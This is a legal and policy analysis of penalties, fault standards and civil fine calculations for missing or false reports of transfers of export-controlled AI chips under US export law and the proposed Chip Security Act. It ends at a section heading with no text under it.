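# Penalties and Knowledge Standards for False or Missing AI Chip Transfer Reports

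## Chip transfer reports and the ways they can fail

A chip transfer report is a notice to the United States government that controlled AI chips have changed owner or location. The chips are the processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, that companies use to train and run large AI systems. The US restricts their export to China and a number of other countries, and several proposals would require owners, exporters or resellers to file transfer reports. Such a requirement needs penalties for owners who fail to report, report late or report something false. The severity of the penalty should depend largely on what the owner knew and how much care it took.

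The reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial goods that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its authority, makes certain acts unlawful, and sets the penalties for them. Under ECRA, BIS issues the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR sort goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers and assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. The rules apply to exports from the US, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within one foreign country.

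BIS knows much more about a chip's initial export than about its later transfers. Exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the US, but the chips may then change hands several more times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that sell to a scattered network of smaller resellers around the world. Those foreign resellers remain liable under the EAR. But the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log, so BIS's files show how much has been shipped to a company over time, not what it has on site today.

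Some narrower reporting duties already exist. BIS's *Part 743*, the part of the EAR on special reports, requires chip fabricators to report quarterly on the advanced chips they make for certain designers, which covers the start of the chain. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers later stages by adding license requirements for advanced computing items going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts transactions with qualifying US-headquartered recipients if the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

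As of 6 December 2026, no US rule put such a duty on owners of controlled chips in general. Congress was considering a related measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the Act to the annual defense bill.

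### The draft section 743.7

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, wrote the most concrete proposal for a general duty. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their paper in June 2025. Its appendix contains text for a new section 743.7 of the EAR, which the two authors think BIS could adopt with its existing powers and budget. (BIS already uses that section number for reports on an unrelated transistor technology, so it serves here only as a label.)

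The duty to report begins when more than 100 items under ECCN 4A090 change location or ownership within any three-month period and the change involves a foreign location or a foreign entity. Because 4A090 covers computers and assemblies, the natural unit is the server rather than the chip. A company could sell 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips, without owing a report, but one more server would trigger the duty. The three-month window makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a large sale into small ones. However, the draft does not specify whose transfers count toward the total, so a seller who spread the servers across several affiliated companies could argue that each had its own count.

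The appendix to Grunewald and Fist's paper makes whoever owns the chips before a transfer responsible for reporting it. In a sale, the seller must "ensure" that BIS gets the report. If the chips move without changing owners, the owner must file. The body of the paper is less precise, saying that "anyone who initiates" a transaction reports it, which could include the buyer. The appendix is the better guide because only it is written as a regulation.

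The filer would email BIS a purchase order, if one exists, and a spreadsheet with a row for each item. Each row would contain:

- the serial number, taken from the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector could read on the device
- the product name, the ECCN and whether the owner has declared the item lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the new location
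- the dates on which the parties expect the transaction to begin and to end

A seller can take the serial numbers and product names from its own stock records, but it has to rely on the buyer for much of the rest, especially for who operates the building where the servers will end up. The list also omits the filer's name and the address the servers left, so BIS would have to get those from the email, the purchase order or an earlier report on the same serial numbers.

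Under the draft in the appendix, a report is due by the last day of the month following the month of the transfer. Reports of sales on 1 March and 31 March would both be due by 30 April, which gives one seller sixty days and the other thirty. The body of the paper simplifies the deadline to "within a month", which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* describes as a month from the beginning of the transaction. A seller who closed a deal on 1 March and reported it on 20 April would meet the deadline in the appendix but miss the one in the body.

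Grunewald and Fist modeled their text on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras. That rule also starts above 100 items, but it covers only exports to one listed group of countries, and only the exporter has to report, twice a year. The chip draft would extend the same form to every later owner abroad, but it keeps some of the old wording. The paragraph on required data still refers to "each export", and the paragraph on dates applies the duty to "exports made on or after" a day to be filled in. A foreign reseller who sold servers to a neighbor in the same city could argue that it had exported nothing. The rest of the draft is plainly meant to cover such sales, but it would be better to fix the wording before imposing penalties under the rule.

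### An innocent failure

The draft defines ownership changes and location changes very broadly. An ownership change is any transfer of ownership, including gifts and transfers between affiliated companies, even if the servers don't move. A merger may count if it gives a new entity control of the items, but loans and leases don't count as ownership changes. A location change is any movement from one physical address to another, expressly including a move between two buildings of the same company. Even a temporary move for a demonstration or test counts unless an exemption applies.

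Suppose a data center company in Malaysia moves its 120 servers to a newer building across the road for better cooling. The owner, staff, workload and customers all stay the same. Under the draft, the company must still report the move to BIS because the address has changed, the location is foreign and the count is above 100. The facilities manager who orders the move has little reason to think of American export law, but if nobody files, the company has committed the same violation as a smuggler who files nothing.

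The problem is worse if the company moves the servers in batches, as companies normally would. Suppose it moves 40 in May, 40 in June and 40 in July. The total passes 100 only in July. But the draft sets the deadline by the month of each transfer, so the report on the May batch was due on 30 June, when only 80 servers had moved and the company had no duty to report. BIS could fix this by counting the deadline from the day the total passes 100, but the draft doesn't do so. Without that change, a careful company would have to report every small move as a precaution.

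Leasing creates a similar problem. A lease does not transfer ownership, so if the customer moves the servers to another address, the company that leased them out must still report a move it may not know about.

It is reasonable for the rule to cover every transfer, because chips on their way to a smuggler also move from one address to another, often inside one country and sometimes between companies with the same owner. If internal moves were exempt, a smuggler could easily claim the exemption. BIS would also learn more from the broader rule. But many of the people who break it will have done nothing that export controls exist to prevent, so it is important how the rule treats fault.

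### What the draft leaves open

The draft contains no penalty or knowledge standard, and Grunewald and Fist rely on the rest of the EAR for both. They expect small distributors abroad to file because failing to "would violate the EAR and incur hefty penalties". They add that BIS could put offenders on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive specified US goods. They do not distinguish between an owner who forgot and one who lied.

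The draft also doesn't include a certification, and neither does the camera rule it is based on. Another rule in the same part of the EAR, on exports of high-performance computers, has the same month-end deadline and also requires serial numbers and end-user details. But under that rule the exporter must sign a line certifying that the report is accurate "to the best of his or her knowledge". An exporter who believes a lying customer and signs that line has at least made a true certification. Without such a line, the treatment of an honest error in a chip report would depend entirely on the general provisions of export law.

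Those provisions, and the other reporting laws that Congress might copy, use five levels of fault. Under strict liability, an owner is liable for a missing report regardless of what it knew or intended. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, for instance by never checking whether a sale had to be reported. Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk, and courts differ on whether the person must be aware of that risk. Knowledge means awareness of a fact, though BIS's definition in the EAR also includes awareness of a high probability that the fact is true. Willfulness means doing something one knows is unlawful, and ECRA requires it for criminal penalties.

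### Six kinds of failure

A hypothetical sale illustrates the differences. Suppose the draft is in force and, in March, a reseller outside the United States sells another company 120 servers, each with eight controlled chips. At an assumed price of $300,000 per server, the sale covers 960 chips and is worth $36 million. The price is plausible, since Grunewald and Fist cite press reports of a smuggled order of servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million, or $400,000 for every eight chips. With 120 items, the sale is over the threshold, and the reseller must report it by 30 April. The reseller could fail to file a report, or it could file on time but name a false buyer.

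These facts do not establish whether the sale itself needed a license. If it did and the reseller had none, the sale would be a separate violation even if the transfer report were perfect.

Between silence and a lie there are several other ways for the same report to go wrong.

| Failure | How it could happen in the 120-server sale |
| --- | --- |
| Never filed | The reseller sends BIS nothing, by 30 April or later. |
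| Late | The reseller files a full and accurate report on 20 May. |
| Incomplete | The reseller lists all 120 serial numbers but leaves out who operates the data center. |
| Wrong by mistake | A clerk miscopies a serial number, or the buyer gives a false address and the reseller believes it. |
| Knowingly false | The reseller names a company that it knows is not the buyer. |
| True when filed, later out of date | In October the buyer moves some of the servers to another address. |

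A missing report is the hardest to interpret because BIS has no document to examine and may not even know that there was a sale. The reseller may not have known about the rule, an employee may have forgotten to file, or the reseller may have kept quiet to hide the buyer. These cases look identical from the outside. A late report is much easier to judge because the two dates establish the breach. The government also gets the information, although the servers may have been moved by then.

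A reseller might leave the data center's operator blank because the buyer had not yet chosen a site, or because the name would have alarmed BIS. Honest errors are almost unavoidable because the filing is so large. With twelve entries for each server, the spreadsheet for this sale would hold 1,440 entries. False information supplied by the buyer is a more troublesome problem. If a front company deceives the reseller, the reseller's report will contain a false name, and it can be identical to a report from a reseller who took part in the scheme. Only evidence from outside the report, such as emails, payments or warning signs that the reseller ignored, can distinguish the two.

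In the case of the stale report, the reseller did everything right. The draft contains no duty to update or correct an earlier filing. If the buyer, who is now the owner, moves all 120 servers in October, it must file a new report with BIS, and the reseller doesn't have to file anything. If the buyer moves only 80, and no others within three months, nobody has to file a report. BIS's database would then show the wrong address for 80 servers, or 640 chips, even though nobody had broken the rule.

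## How export-control law would reach a missing or false report

The draft section 743.7 does not need its own penalties, because ECRA makes it unlawful to breach any reporting duty that BIS adds to the EAR. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* lists the unlawful acts. It begins with a general ban on violating ECRA or any regulation, order, license or other authorization issued under it, or causing someone else to do so. It then lists ten specific acts, lettered (A) to (J), several of which would apply to transfer reports.

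### Missing, late and incomplete reports

The most direct prohibition is paragraph (a)(2)(H), under which no person may "fail or refuse to comply" with a reporting or record-keeping requirement of the EAR, or of an order, license or authorization. In the sale of 120 servers, this plainly covers a reseller who files nothing. It also covers one who files on 20 May, because the 30 April deadline is part of the requirement, and one who leaves out the name of the data center's operator, which the rule requires. The paragraph does not mention knowledge, which affects how much fault the government must prove.

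Paragraph (a)(2)(A) is a catch-all that forbids doing anything ECRA, the EAR or a license prohibits, or failing to do anything they require. It adds little when a report is missing, because the reporting offense already applies. But the reporting offense covers only requirements in the EAR or in an order, license or authorization, so the catch-all matters more if Congress writes a reporting duty into ECRA itself. It also matters more for other kinds of duties, such as a rule that owners keep serial numbers legible.

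People other than the filer can be liable too. Paragraph (a)(2)(B) applies to anyone who causes, induces, permits or approves "the omission of any act required". A parent company that tells its subsidiary not to file would violate it. A buyer who makes a complete report impossible by refusing to tell the reseller where the servers are going would arguably violate it too.

Paragraph (a)(2)(E) forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, finance or transport an item without authorization if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. A missing transfer report would be such a violation. If a second buyer learned that the reseller had never reported the first sale, it could not lawfully buy the servers, and a bank that knew this could not lawfully finance the purchase. This would give everyone later in the supply chain a reason to ask for proof of filing, which would help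 because BIS can't watch every resale.

But the same paragraph could bar an innocent owner from using its chips. The Malaysian company that moved its servers across the road did not know about the rule. Once its lawyer explains the mistake, the company knows that a violation has occurred in connection with servers it is using and storing. Read literally, the law then requires the company to switch them off until BIS gives permission. BIS could avoid this by stating in the rule that a late but complete report restores the right to use and sell the chips.

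### False and misleading reports

Paragraph (a)(2)(F) bans false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department or any other US agency, and bans falsifying or concealing a material fact. It applies in three settings: investigations and similar proceedings, export control documents and reports under the EAR, and statements made to bring about an export, reexport or in-country transfer. A transfer report under section 743.7 would fall under the second.

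The ban also covers false statements made "indirectly through any other person". If a front company gives the reseller a false address and the reseller copies it into the spreadsheet, the front company has made a false statement to BIS through the reseller. The reseller has also submitted a false statement, but unknowingly.

The word "material" appears only in the part about falsifying or concealing facts. On the plain wording, a false statement doesn't have to be important to be unlawful, so one wrong digit among the 1,440 entries would count. A filer could argue that Congress can't have meant to outlaw typing errors, and BIS would be unlikely to investigate one. The rule would still be better if it let filers correct small errors without penalty instead of leaving them to hope for leniency.

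Failing to file a report can also amount to concealment, because the paragraph covers any report "filed or required to be filed". If a reseller withholds the report to hide the buyer, the government could charge both a failure to report and the concealment of a material fact. The concealment case would be much weaker against a reseller who forgot, because concealing something ordinarily means hiding it on purpose. This is one of the few places where the statute's wording distinguishes forgetfulness from dishonesty.

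### Reports that go out of date

A true report can become misleading later, as when the buyer moves 80 of the servers in October. Paragraph (a)(3) addresses changed facts in two sentences. The first treats any statement by any person as "continuing in effect" for purposes of the false-statement ban. The second requires anyone who has made a statement to Commerce to notify the department in writing of any material change, immediately after receiving information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the change. But this duty applies only to statements "relating to any order, license, or other authorization" under ECRA.

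A stand-alone transfer report may not relate to any of those. If the servers originally left the United States under a BIS license that named their destination, the government could argue that every later report relates to that license. The phrase "relating to" is broad, and a licensing officer would want to know about a new address. The argument fails if the servers went to a country for which the exporter needed no license or other authorization. Two resellers could therefore file identical reports and learn of identical moves, but only the one whose servers left under such a license would have to write to BIS.

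The government could instead rely on the first sentence and argue that if the March report continues in effect, by October it is a false statement about where 80 servers are. But this reading makes the limit in the second sentence pointless, since every filer would have to correct every report anyway. The reseller can also answer that its report described a March sale and delivery, both of which happened as described.

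Section 764.2(g) of the EAR, BIS's own version of the provision, is broader than the statute. It requires everyone who has made a statement to report material changes, whether or not the statement related to an order, license or authorization. Under that wording, the reseller would have to tell BIS about the October move if it heard of it. The reseller could object that an agency can't use a regulation to extend a duty that Congress limited, and BIS would answer that ECRA gives it broad power to make rules.

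A transfer rule should specify who updates a report and for how long, regardless of who wins that argument. Without a time limit, resellers would have to write to BIS years later about servers they no longer own. The current owner is best placed to file, since it knows where the servers are. To catch the October move, BIS would also have to drop the 100-item threshold for servers already in its database.

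### Four ways to attach the penalties

A new BIS rule, such as section 743.7, is the quickest way to connect a reporting duty to these offenses. The reporting and false-statement offenses would both apply from the first day, to foreign resellers as well as American exporters. ECRA also lets Commerce set civil penalty standards by regulation, based on factors such as seriousness and culpability, so BIS could treat forgetful and dishonest filers differently without waiting for Congress. But a later administration could repeal the rule, and an owner could challenge it as exceeding BIS's powers. BIS would have a decent answer, because the next section of the U.S. Code lets Commerce require records "and any other information" from anyone subject to ECRA, though Commerce has this power to enforce the Act, not to run a permanent register.

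BIS could instead write the reporting duty into export licenses. This is the firmest option legally, since the exporter has asked for permission and BIS may attach terms to it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) uses similar reasoning when it does not count new license requirements as private-sector mandates because exporters have no presumption of approval. That classification is for budget purposes and does not settle what powers BIS has. A license condition also solves the problem of stale reports, because a statement made under it clearly relates to a license, so the duty to correct applies. BIS can also revoke the license of a holder who breaks the condition.

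License conditions leave a gap in coverage because they bind only the company that holds the license, which is usually near the start of the chain. A reseller two sales later may have no license and may never have seen one. Chips shipped without a license are not covered unless BIS makes reporting a condition of the exemption they use, as it did in November 2026 for some shipments to five countries. An exporter who forgets to report under such an exemption may lose it, which would make the shipment an unlicensed export, a far more serious matter than a late form.

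Congress could also create the duty in a separate statute and deem any breach of it a violation of ECRA. This would apply the existing penalties and enforcement powers to the new duty, but it can leave gaps. The false-statement offense covers reports under the EAR. If Commerce put the new duty in a separate set of regulations, a false report might violate those regulations only if they expressly required accuracy. Criminal forfeiture is also uncertain, because it applies to convictions for violating controls imposed under one particular section of ECRA, and a free-standing reporting duty would not obviously be such a control.

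Congress can avoid these problems by amending ECRA directly. Representative Brian Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on license requirements for chip exports, does this by inserting a new section 1758A into the Act. Section 4819 then applies to the new section without a deeming clause, because section 4819 enforces the Act.

The most ambitious option is a statute with its own penalties. Congress could set a small fixed fine for lateness and a large one for lying. It could also include a safe harbor that BIS could not withdraw, or give the reports to another agency. Congress would have to supply everything that ECRA already provides, including hearings, subpoenas and confidentiality rules, and decide whether section 4819 still applies. If the new statute fined an honest mistake $5,000 but BIS could charge the same mistake under ECRA, the filer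 could still face ECRA's larger penalty.

For transfers abroad, a BIS rule looks like the best starting point, supplemented by license conditions for the largest exports. Congress would need a statute to force BIS to act, to make it match penalties to the degree of fault, or to cover sales that ECRA does not control.

### The Chip Security Act, version by version

Congress has been working on a deeming statute, the Chip Security Act. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning some way of checking that nobody has diverted them. The mechanism could be software that locates a chip by exchanging signals with a trusted server, an on-site audit, or a periodic attestation by a US-headquartered company. The Act's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, has kept a reporting clause in every version, but the clause has changed a great deal.

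Huizenga's original bill from May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given Commerce 180 days to impose a reporting duty on holders of an export license or other authorization. They would have had to "promptly report" if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. A July 2025 redline, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended Commerce's deadline to one year.

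In August 2025 Huizenga prepared the bill as an addition to that year's defense bill. This discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept the "credible information" test and the one-year deadline. It also let Commerce keep a record of every chip's location and user and demand information for that record from license holders. The drafters had evidently not settled what this clause meant, because the draft contains a bracketed question about what record it requires anyone to maintain.

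The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substantially different text in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Congressman Huizenga's office. Its reporting clause, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required Commerce to issue a final rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the 2027 defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It repeats the clause almost word for word, except that the final rule "may include" the duty.

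| Version | What triggers a report | Who must report | Must Commerce create the duty? | Who must supply records on demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Holders of a license or other authorization | Yes, within 180 days | Holders of a license or other authorization |
| August 2025 | Credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Holders of a license or other authorization | Yes, within one year | Holders of a license or other authorization |
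| March 2026 | A mechanism fails to rule out illegal diversion, or there is evidence of tampering | Left to the rule | Yes, within one year | Also firms without a license that make, sell or transfer chips |
| June 2026 | A mechanism fails to rule out illegal diversion, or there is evidence of tampering | Left to the rule | No | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |

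None of these versions would create a general transfer report. Under the June 2026 text, the reseller could sell its 120 servers without telling BIS, as long as the mechanism kept confirming that the chips had not gone to China or another destination of concern. The 2025 versions come closer to a general report because they cover any location that differs from the one in the application. If the Malaysian company had a license naming its old building, it would have to report its move across the road under the 2025 versions but not under the June 2026 text.

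The two triggers also differ in whether ignorance excuses a failure to report. Under the "credible information" test, a license holder has no duty to report until it learns such information, and the bill does not require it to investigate. A company can therefore avoid the duty by not asking its customers questions. The newer test depends on the mechanism, so someone must report a chip that stops responding or that an auditor can't find, even without evidence of smuggling. This rule is stronger, but it will produce many false alarms, since a power cut or software update can also stop a chip from responding.

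To address false alarms, the June text directs Commerce to take into account "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism. An owner whose servers drop offline could check the network, fix the fault and file nothing if the chips then confirm their location. No version specifies how long a reasonable time is. Two days would be hard on a small data center, but two months would give a smuggler time to move the servers. It is also unclear whether an owner with evidence of tampering gets the same grace period. There is little reason to allow one, because evidence of tampering matters just as much to BIS after a repair.

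### The deeming clause and the power to demand records

Neither 2025 version included a deeming clause, so violating the duties in either version would have carried ECRA penalties only if Commerce had imposed those duties through the EAR, a license or another instrument under ECRA. The June text includes such a clause, under which a violation of the section, or of any regulation or order under it, "shall be deemed a violation" of ECRA. It also carries over ECRA's provisions on confidentiality and administrative procedure.

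If Commerce's final rule requires reporting, a missed report is an ECRA violation under the clause. If Commerce uses its discretion to leave reporting out, the clause covers only failures to install the security mechanism or to answer demands for information. Even then, a false statement could break the law if the company's security mechanism is a signed statement that it can account for all its chips.

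The power to demand information may matter more to BIS than the optional report. Commerce could verify an exported chip's owner and location, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require a long list of people to supply the data. ECRA already lets Commerce demand records and issue subpoenas for enforcement. The June text would add a clear basis for a standing register. It would also name people BIS might otherwise have trouble including in an investigation, such as those who provide physical security.

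Commerce can't use its power to ask for information to demand details of a resale it has never heard of. It could try to get around this with a standing demand, for instance by ordering every seller to supply the buyer's name within thirty days of any sale. That order would effectively require transfer reports, and anyone who ignored it would face penalties under the deeming clause. But the power covers products "being exported, re-exported, or in-country-transferred to a foreign country", and a reseller could argue that servers which arrived two years ago are no longer being exported. The list also mentions only "licensed" transfers, although its reference to "sale" is broader. Commerce also doesn't have to use the power at all. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, considers this a mistake because the records would be useful for enforcement and perhaps for verifying a future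 treaty.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the March version to lead to penalties for very few additional people. It estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also treated the demands on firms without licenses as a new private-sector mandate, but expected compliance to cost little because those firms should have the information at hand. That seems right for a distributor's sales records, but less convincing for the current location of servers the distributor has sold.

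As of 6 December 2026, the defense bill's final text did not appear to be public, so it was unclear which reporting clause survived. The House passed its own version in July, 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The same month, the Senate's managers planned to add the Chip Security Act to a package of changes to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip bills for the first time. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the package within days.

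The points to check in the final text are, first, whether the rule "includes" reporting or "may include" it and, second, whether the deeming clause remains. Even the June timetable would give Commerce a year after enactment to finish the rule, so a bill signed in December 2026 would not require a reporting duty to be in place before December 2027.

### Resales inside the United States

None of this covers sales between two parties in the United States. Suppose a distributor in California sells 120 servers to a newly formed company in Texas, which resells them to a Florida company that ships them abroad with false paperwork. Neither domestic sale is an export, a reexport, or an in-country transfer, since in-country transfers can happen only abroad. The draft section 743.7 would apply only if one of the companies were a foreign entity, and a smuggler can easily avoid that by registering an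 American company.

The June version of the Chip Security Act leaves this gap open. Its security requirement and its power to demand information apply to chips that go to or move within a foreign country. One of its rules of construction adds that nothing in the section directs Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. This does not forbid Commerce to act under other laws, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. But a company fighting a domestic reporting rule would cite the rule of construction as evidence that Congress did not want one.

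ECRA does apply to some domestic sellers. If the California distributor knows that the Texas company plans to smuggle the servers, selling them is already unlawful under the paragraph on dealing in items connected with a violation. BIS can also subpoena the sales records once it has a reason to investigate, but it gets no routine notice of the sale. When smuggled servers turn up overseas, BIS has to trace them from the manufacturer through each American buyer, and any of those companies may have dissolved by then.

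BIS might try to fill the gap by regulation, using its power to require information from anyone subject to ECRA. It could argue that it cannot police exports without knowing who holds the chips before export. The opposing argument is stronger, because Congress built ECRA around exports and foreign transfers, and a permanent duty on every American owner to report ordinary sales would regulate domestic trade. A court would probably want clearer permission from Congress than a general power to collect information.

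Congress could give that permission in a short amendment. The amendment would have to require a report when a chip changes owner or location inside the United States, specify who files it, extend Commerce's record-keeping power to chips that have not left the country, and remove or rewrite the rule of construction on domestic chips. The simplest way to attach penalties would be to put the reporting duty in ECRA itself and direct BIS to carry it out through the EAR, so that the existing offenses for missing and false reports apply.

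The reporting burden would fall mostly on law-abiding owners, because American companies routinely buy and move AI servers for reasons unrelated to export. If owners had to report only changes of ownership, a cloud company could move servers between its own buildings without filing a report, and BIS would still learn of the sales from California to Texas and from Texas to Florida. This narrower duty would miss a company that buys chips openly and then exports them itself, but BIS would at least know who had them last.

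## How large a civil penalty could be

A reseller that never reports its $36 million sale could face a maximum civil fine of $374,474, $72 million or nearly $360 million, depending on how BIS and the courts read ECRA. Section 4819(c) of the U.S. Code lets Commerce fine a person, for each violation, up to the greater of a fixed sum or twice "the value of the transaction that is the basis of the violation". When the violation is a missing report, it is unclear how many violations there are and whether the sale is the "transaction".

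The statute sets the fixed sum at $300,000, but agencies adjust such amounts for inflation. In August 2026, eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* listed it as $374,474. It would normally have risen during 2026, but a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data, and the White House budget director told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Some BIS letters also mention $377,700, the maximum under an older emergency-powers law that covers violations from before 13 August 2018.

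### The arithmetic for one missing report

The table applies the formula to the 120 servers, with and without the sale price.

| What counts as one violation | Maximum if the sale is the transaction | Maximum if a reporting breach has no transaction value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The missing report | $72 million | $374,474 |
| Each of the 120 servers | $72 million | $44.9 million |
| Each of the 960 chips | $359.5 million | $359.5 million |

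If the penalty can be based on the sale price, counting violations by server gives the same total as counting by report, because the maximum for each of the 120 servers is twice its price, or $600,000. If it can't, BIS could charge the fixed sum of $374,474 for each server. If each chip is a separate violation, the fixed sum applies either way, because twice a chip's $37,500 share of the server price is far below it. The fixed sum is larger whenever the goods behind a violation are worth less than about $187,000.

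When goods are cheap, the fixed sum per violation can allow a much larger penalty than twice their value. KPMG (2026) describes a manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of industrial brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List without a license. BIS charged 18 violations, so the fixed sum allowed a maximum of about $6.7 million, compared with about $800,000 for twice the brushes' total value. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the brushes, but suspended all of it for a year of probation, so the manufacturer may never pay it.

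### What counts as one violation

Treating each chip as a separate violation has the least support. Draft section 743.7 counts servers, and the report has no separate rows for the chips inside them. Counting by the chip would also mean a fine of ten times the price of the goods for one missing email.

Counting violations by server is more plausible, since the spreadsheet has a row for each server and BIS could argue that the reseller failed to report 120 of them. But ECRA penalizes a failure to comply with a reporting requirement, and the draft requires one report on the sale, however many rows the report has. The Supreme Court counted violations by report in *Bittner v. United States*, a 2023 case about foreign bank accounts.

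BIS's recent cases also suggest that it does not count each item as a separate violation. In January 2026 it settled with Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai subsidiary had helped bring about 13 transfers of equipment to a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The transfers covered 884 items, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, but BIS charged only 13 violations. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, puts the statutory maximum at over $5 million. If BIS had charged a violation for each item, the maximum would have been about $331 million.

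A February 2026 settlement with Teledyne FLIR, a thermal camera maker, included a charge for missing records. A BIS license had allowed a European subsidiary to send a $1,000 camera to an affiliate in Shanghai. The affiliate had to record the date and general location of each demonstration, who attended, the license that authorized it, and the camera's model or serial number. It failed to keep the required records from May 2020 to July 2023. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* counts this failure as a single violation, not one for each demonstration or missing detail. The company paid $1 million for 19 violations, 17 of them for unlicensed exports. BIS did not say how much of that was for the records, but an even split would be about $53,000 per violation.

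Violations are harder to count when a report is false. BIS's guidelines for settling cases, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, give the example of an exporter who misclassifies a product, ships it without the required license and repeats the mistake in two entries on the electronic export filing. BIS counts the shipment and each of the two false statements as separate violations, for a total of three. By that logic, a reseller who names a false buyer in every row of a 120-row report has made 120 false statements, or 360 if the address and telephone number in each row are false too.

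In its settlement with FLIR Systems (later Teledyne FLIR), BIS grouped repeated false statements by subject instead of charging each one separately. For about a year, FLIR had misled officials while seeking a more lenient export classification for a heat sensor. In meetings, a white paper and answers to questions, it described an anti-tamper feature that it never managed to build. It also told officials that the sensor was for smartphones, while planning to put it in other products, including small reconnaissance drones. FLIR made both claims repeatedly, but BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) contains only two charges, one for each claim.

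Settlements list few violations partly because BIS generally includes only the most serious violation per transaction when a case settles before the agency files charges with an administrative law judge. BIS reserves the right to bring every available charge if the company contests the case. A reseller who rejects a settlement over one missing report might therefore face additional charges, including one for concealment.

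Even so, one violation per missing report is the best reading of both the statute and BIS's practice. BIS could change that by requiring a separate notice for each server. The draft's monthly deadlines could also unintentionally multiply violations. If the reseller delivered the 120 servers in three monthly batches and reported none of them, it might have missed three reports. The maximum, not counting any penalty based on the sale price, would then be about $1.1 million instead of $374,474.

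### Whether the price of the sale counts

Even with only one violation, including the sale price raises the maximum almost two-hundredfold. The argument for including it is that the sale made the report necessary and the violation could not be based on any other transaction. A fine that ignored the price would also be the same for a $36 million sale as for a $360 million sale, although the government has much more reason to know about the larger one.

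But in an unlicensed export, the transaction is the thing that the law forbids. If the reseller's sale needed no license, or if the reseller had one, the sale was lawful and the violation was the silence that followed. The fixed sum seems well suited to violations of this kind. (It also has a use for cheap goods, as the case of the brushes shows, so its existence does not prove that Congress had paperwork in mind.)

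BIS would probably start with the sale price. Its guidelines define transaction value as the dollar value of the "subject transaction", as shown by invoices, shipping documents or similar records. If there is no such record, BIS may use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the company. For a lease, it generally uses the value of the lease. The reseller has an invoice for $36 million, so the transaction value would be easy to determine.

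Under this definition, the Malaysian company that moved 120 servers across the road could face an absurd maximum fine of $72 million. The company has no invoice, but BIS could calculate the maximum from the servers' market value. The company's best argument is that the definition assumes a transaction, and moving one's own servers isn't a transaction.

The 2021 FLIR case fits the lower reading. The fixed maximum was then $307,922 per violation, or $615,844 for two. FLIR had disclosed the false statements itself, which under BIS's guidelines halves the maximum in serious cases, and it paid exactly half of $615,844. BIS did not explain its calculation, but the amount is what one would expect if a false statement has no transaction value. FLIR's statements were about a product's classification, not one particular sale, so BIS could argue that the case is different. The missing records at Teledyne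 FLIR do not support either reading, because twice the value of a $1,000 camera is $2,000 and the fixed maximum would apply under both.

The lower reading is better for an honest failure to report a lawful sale. The case for using the sale price is stronger if the reseller lied to make the sale possible, for instance by naming a false buyer so that a supplier would release the servers, because the sale is then the basis of the violation. But ECRA does not make this distinction, so a lawyer would have to warn the reseller about a possible $72 million penalty. BIS could remove the doubt if its reporting rule capped the penalty for an unknowing failure at the fixed sum or well below it.

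### How BIS decides what to ask for

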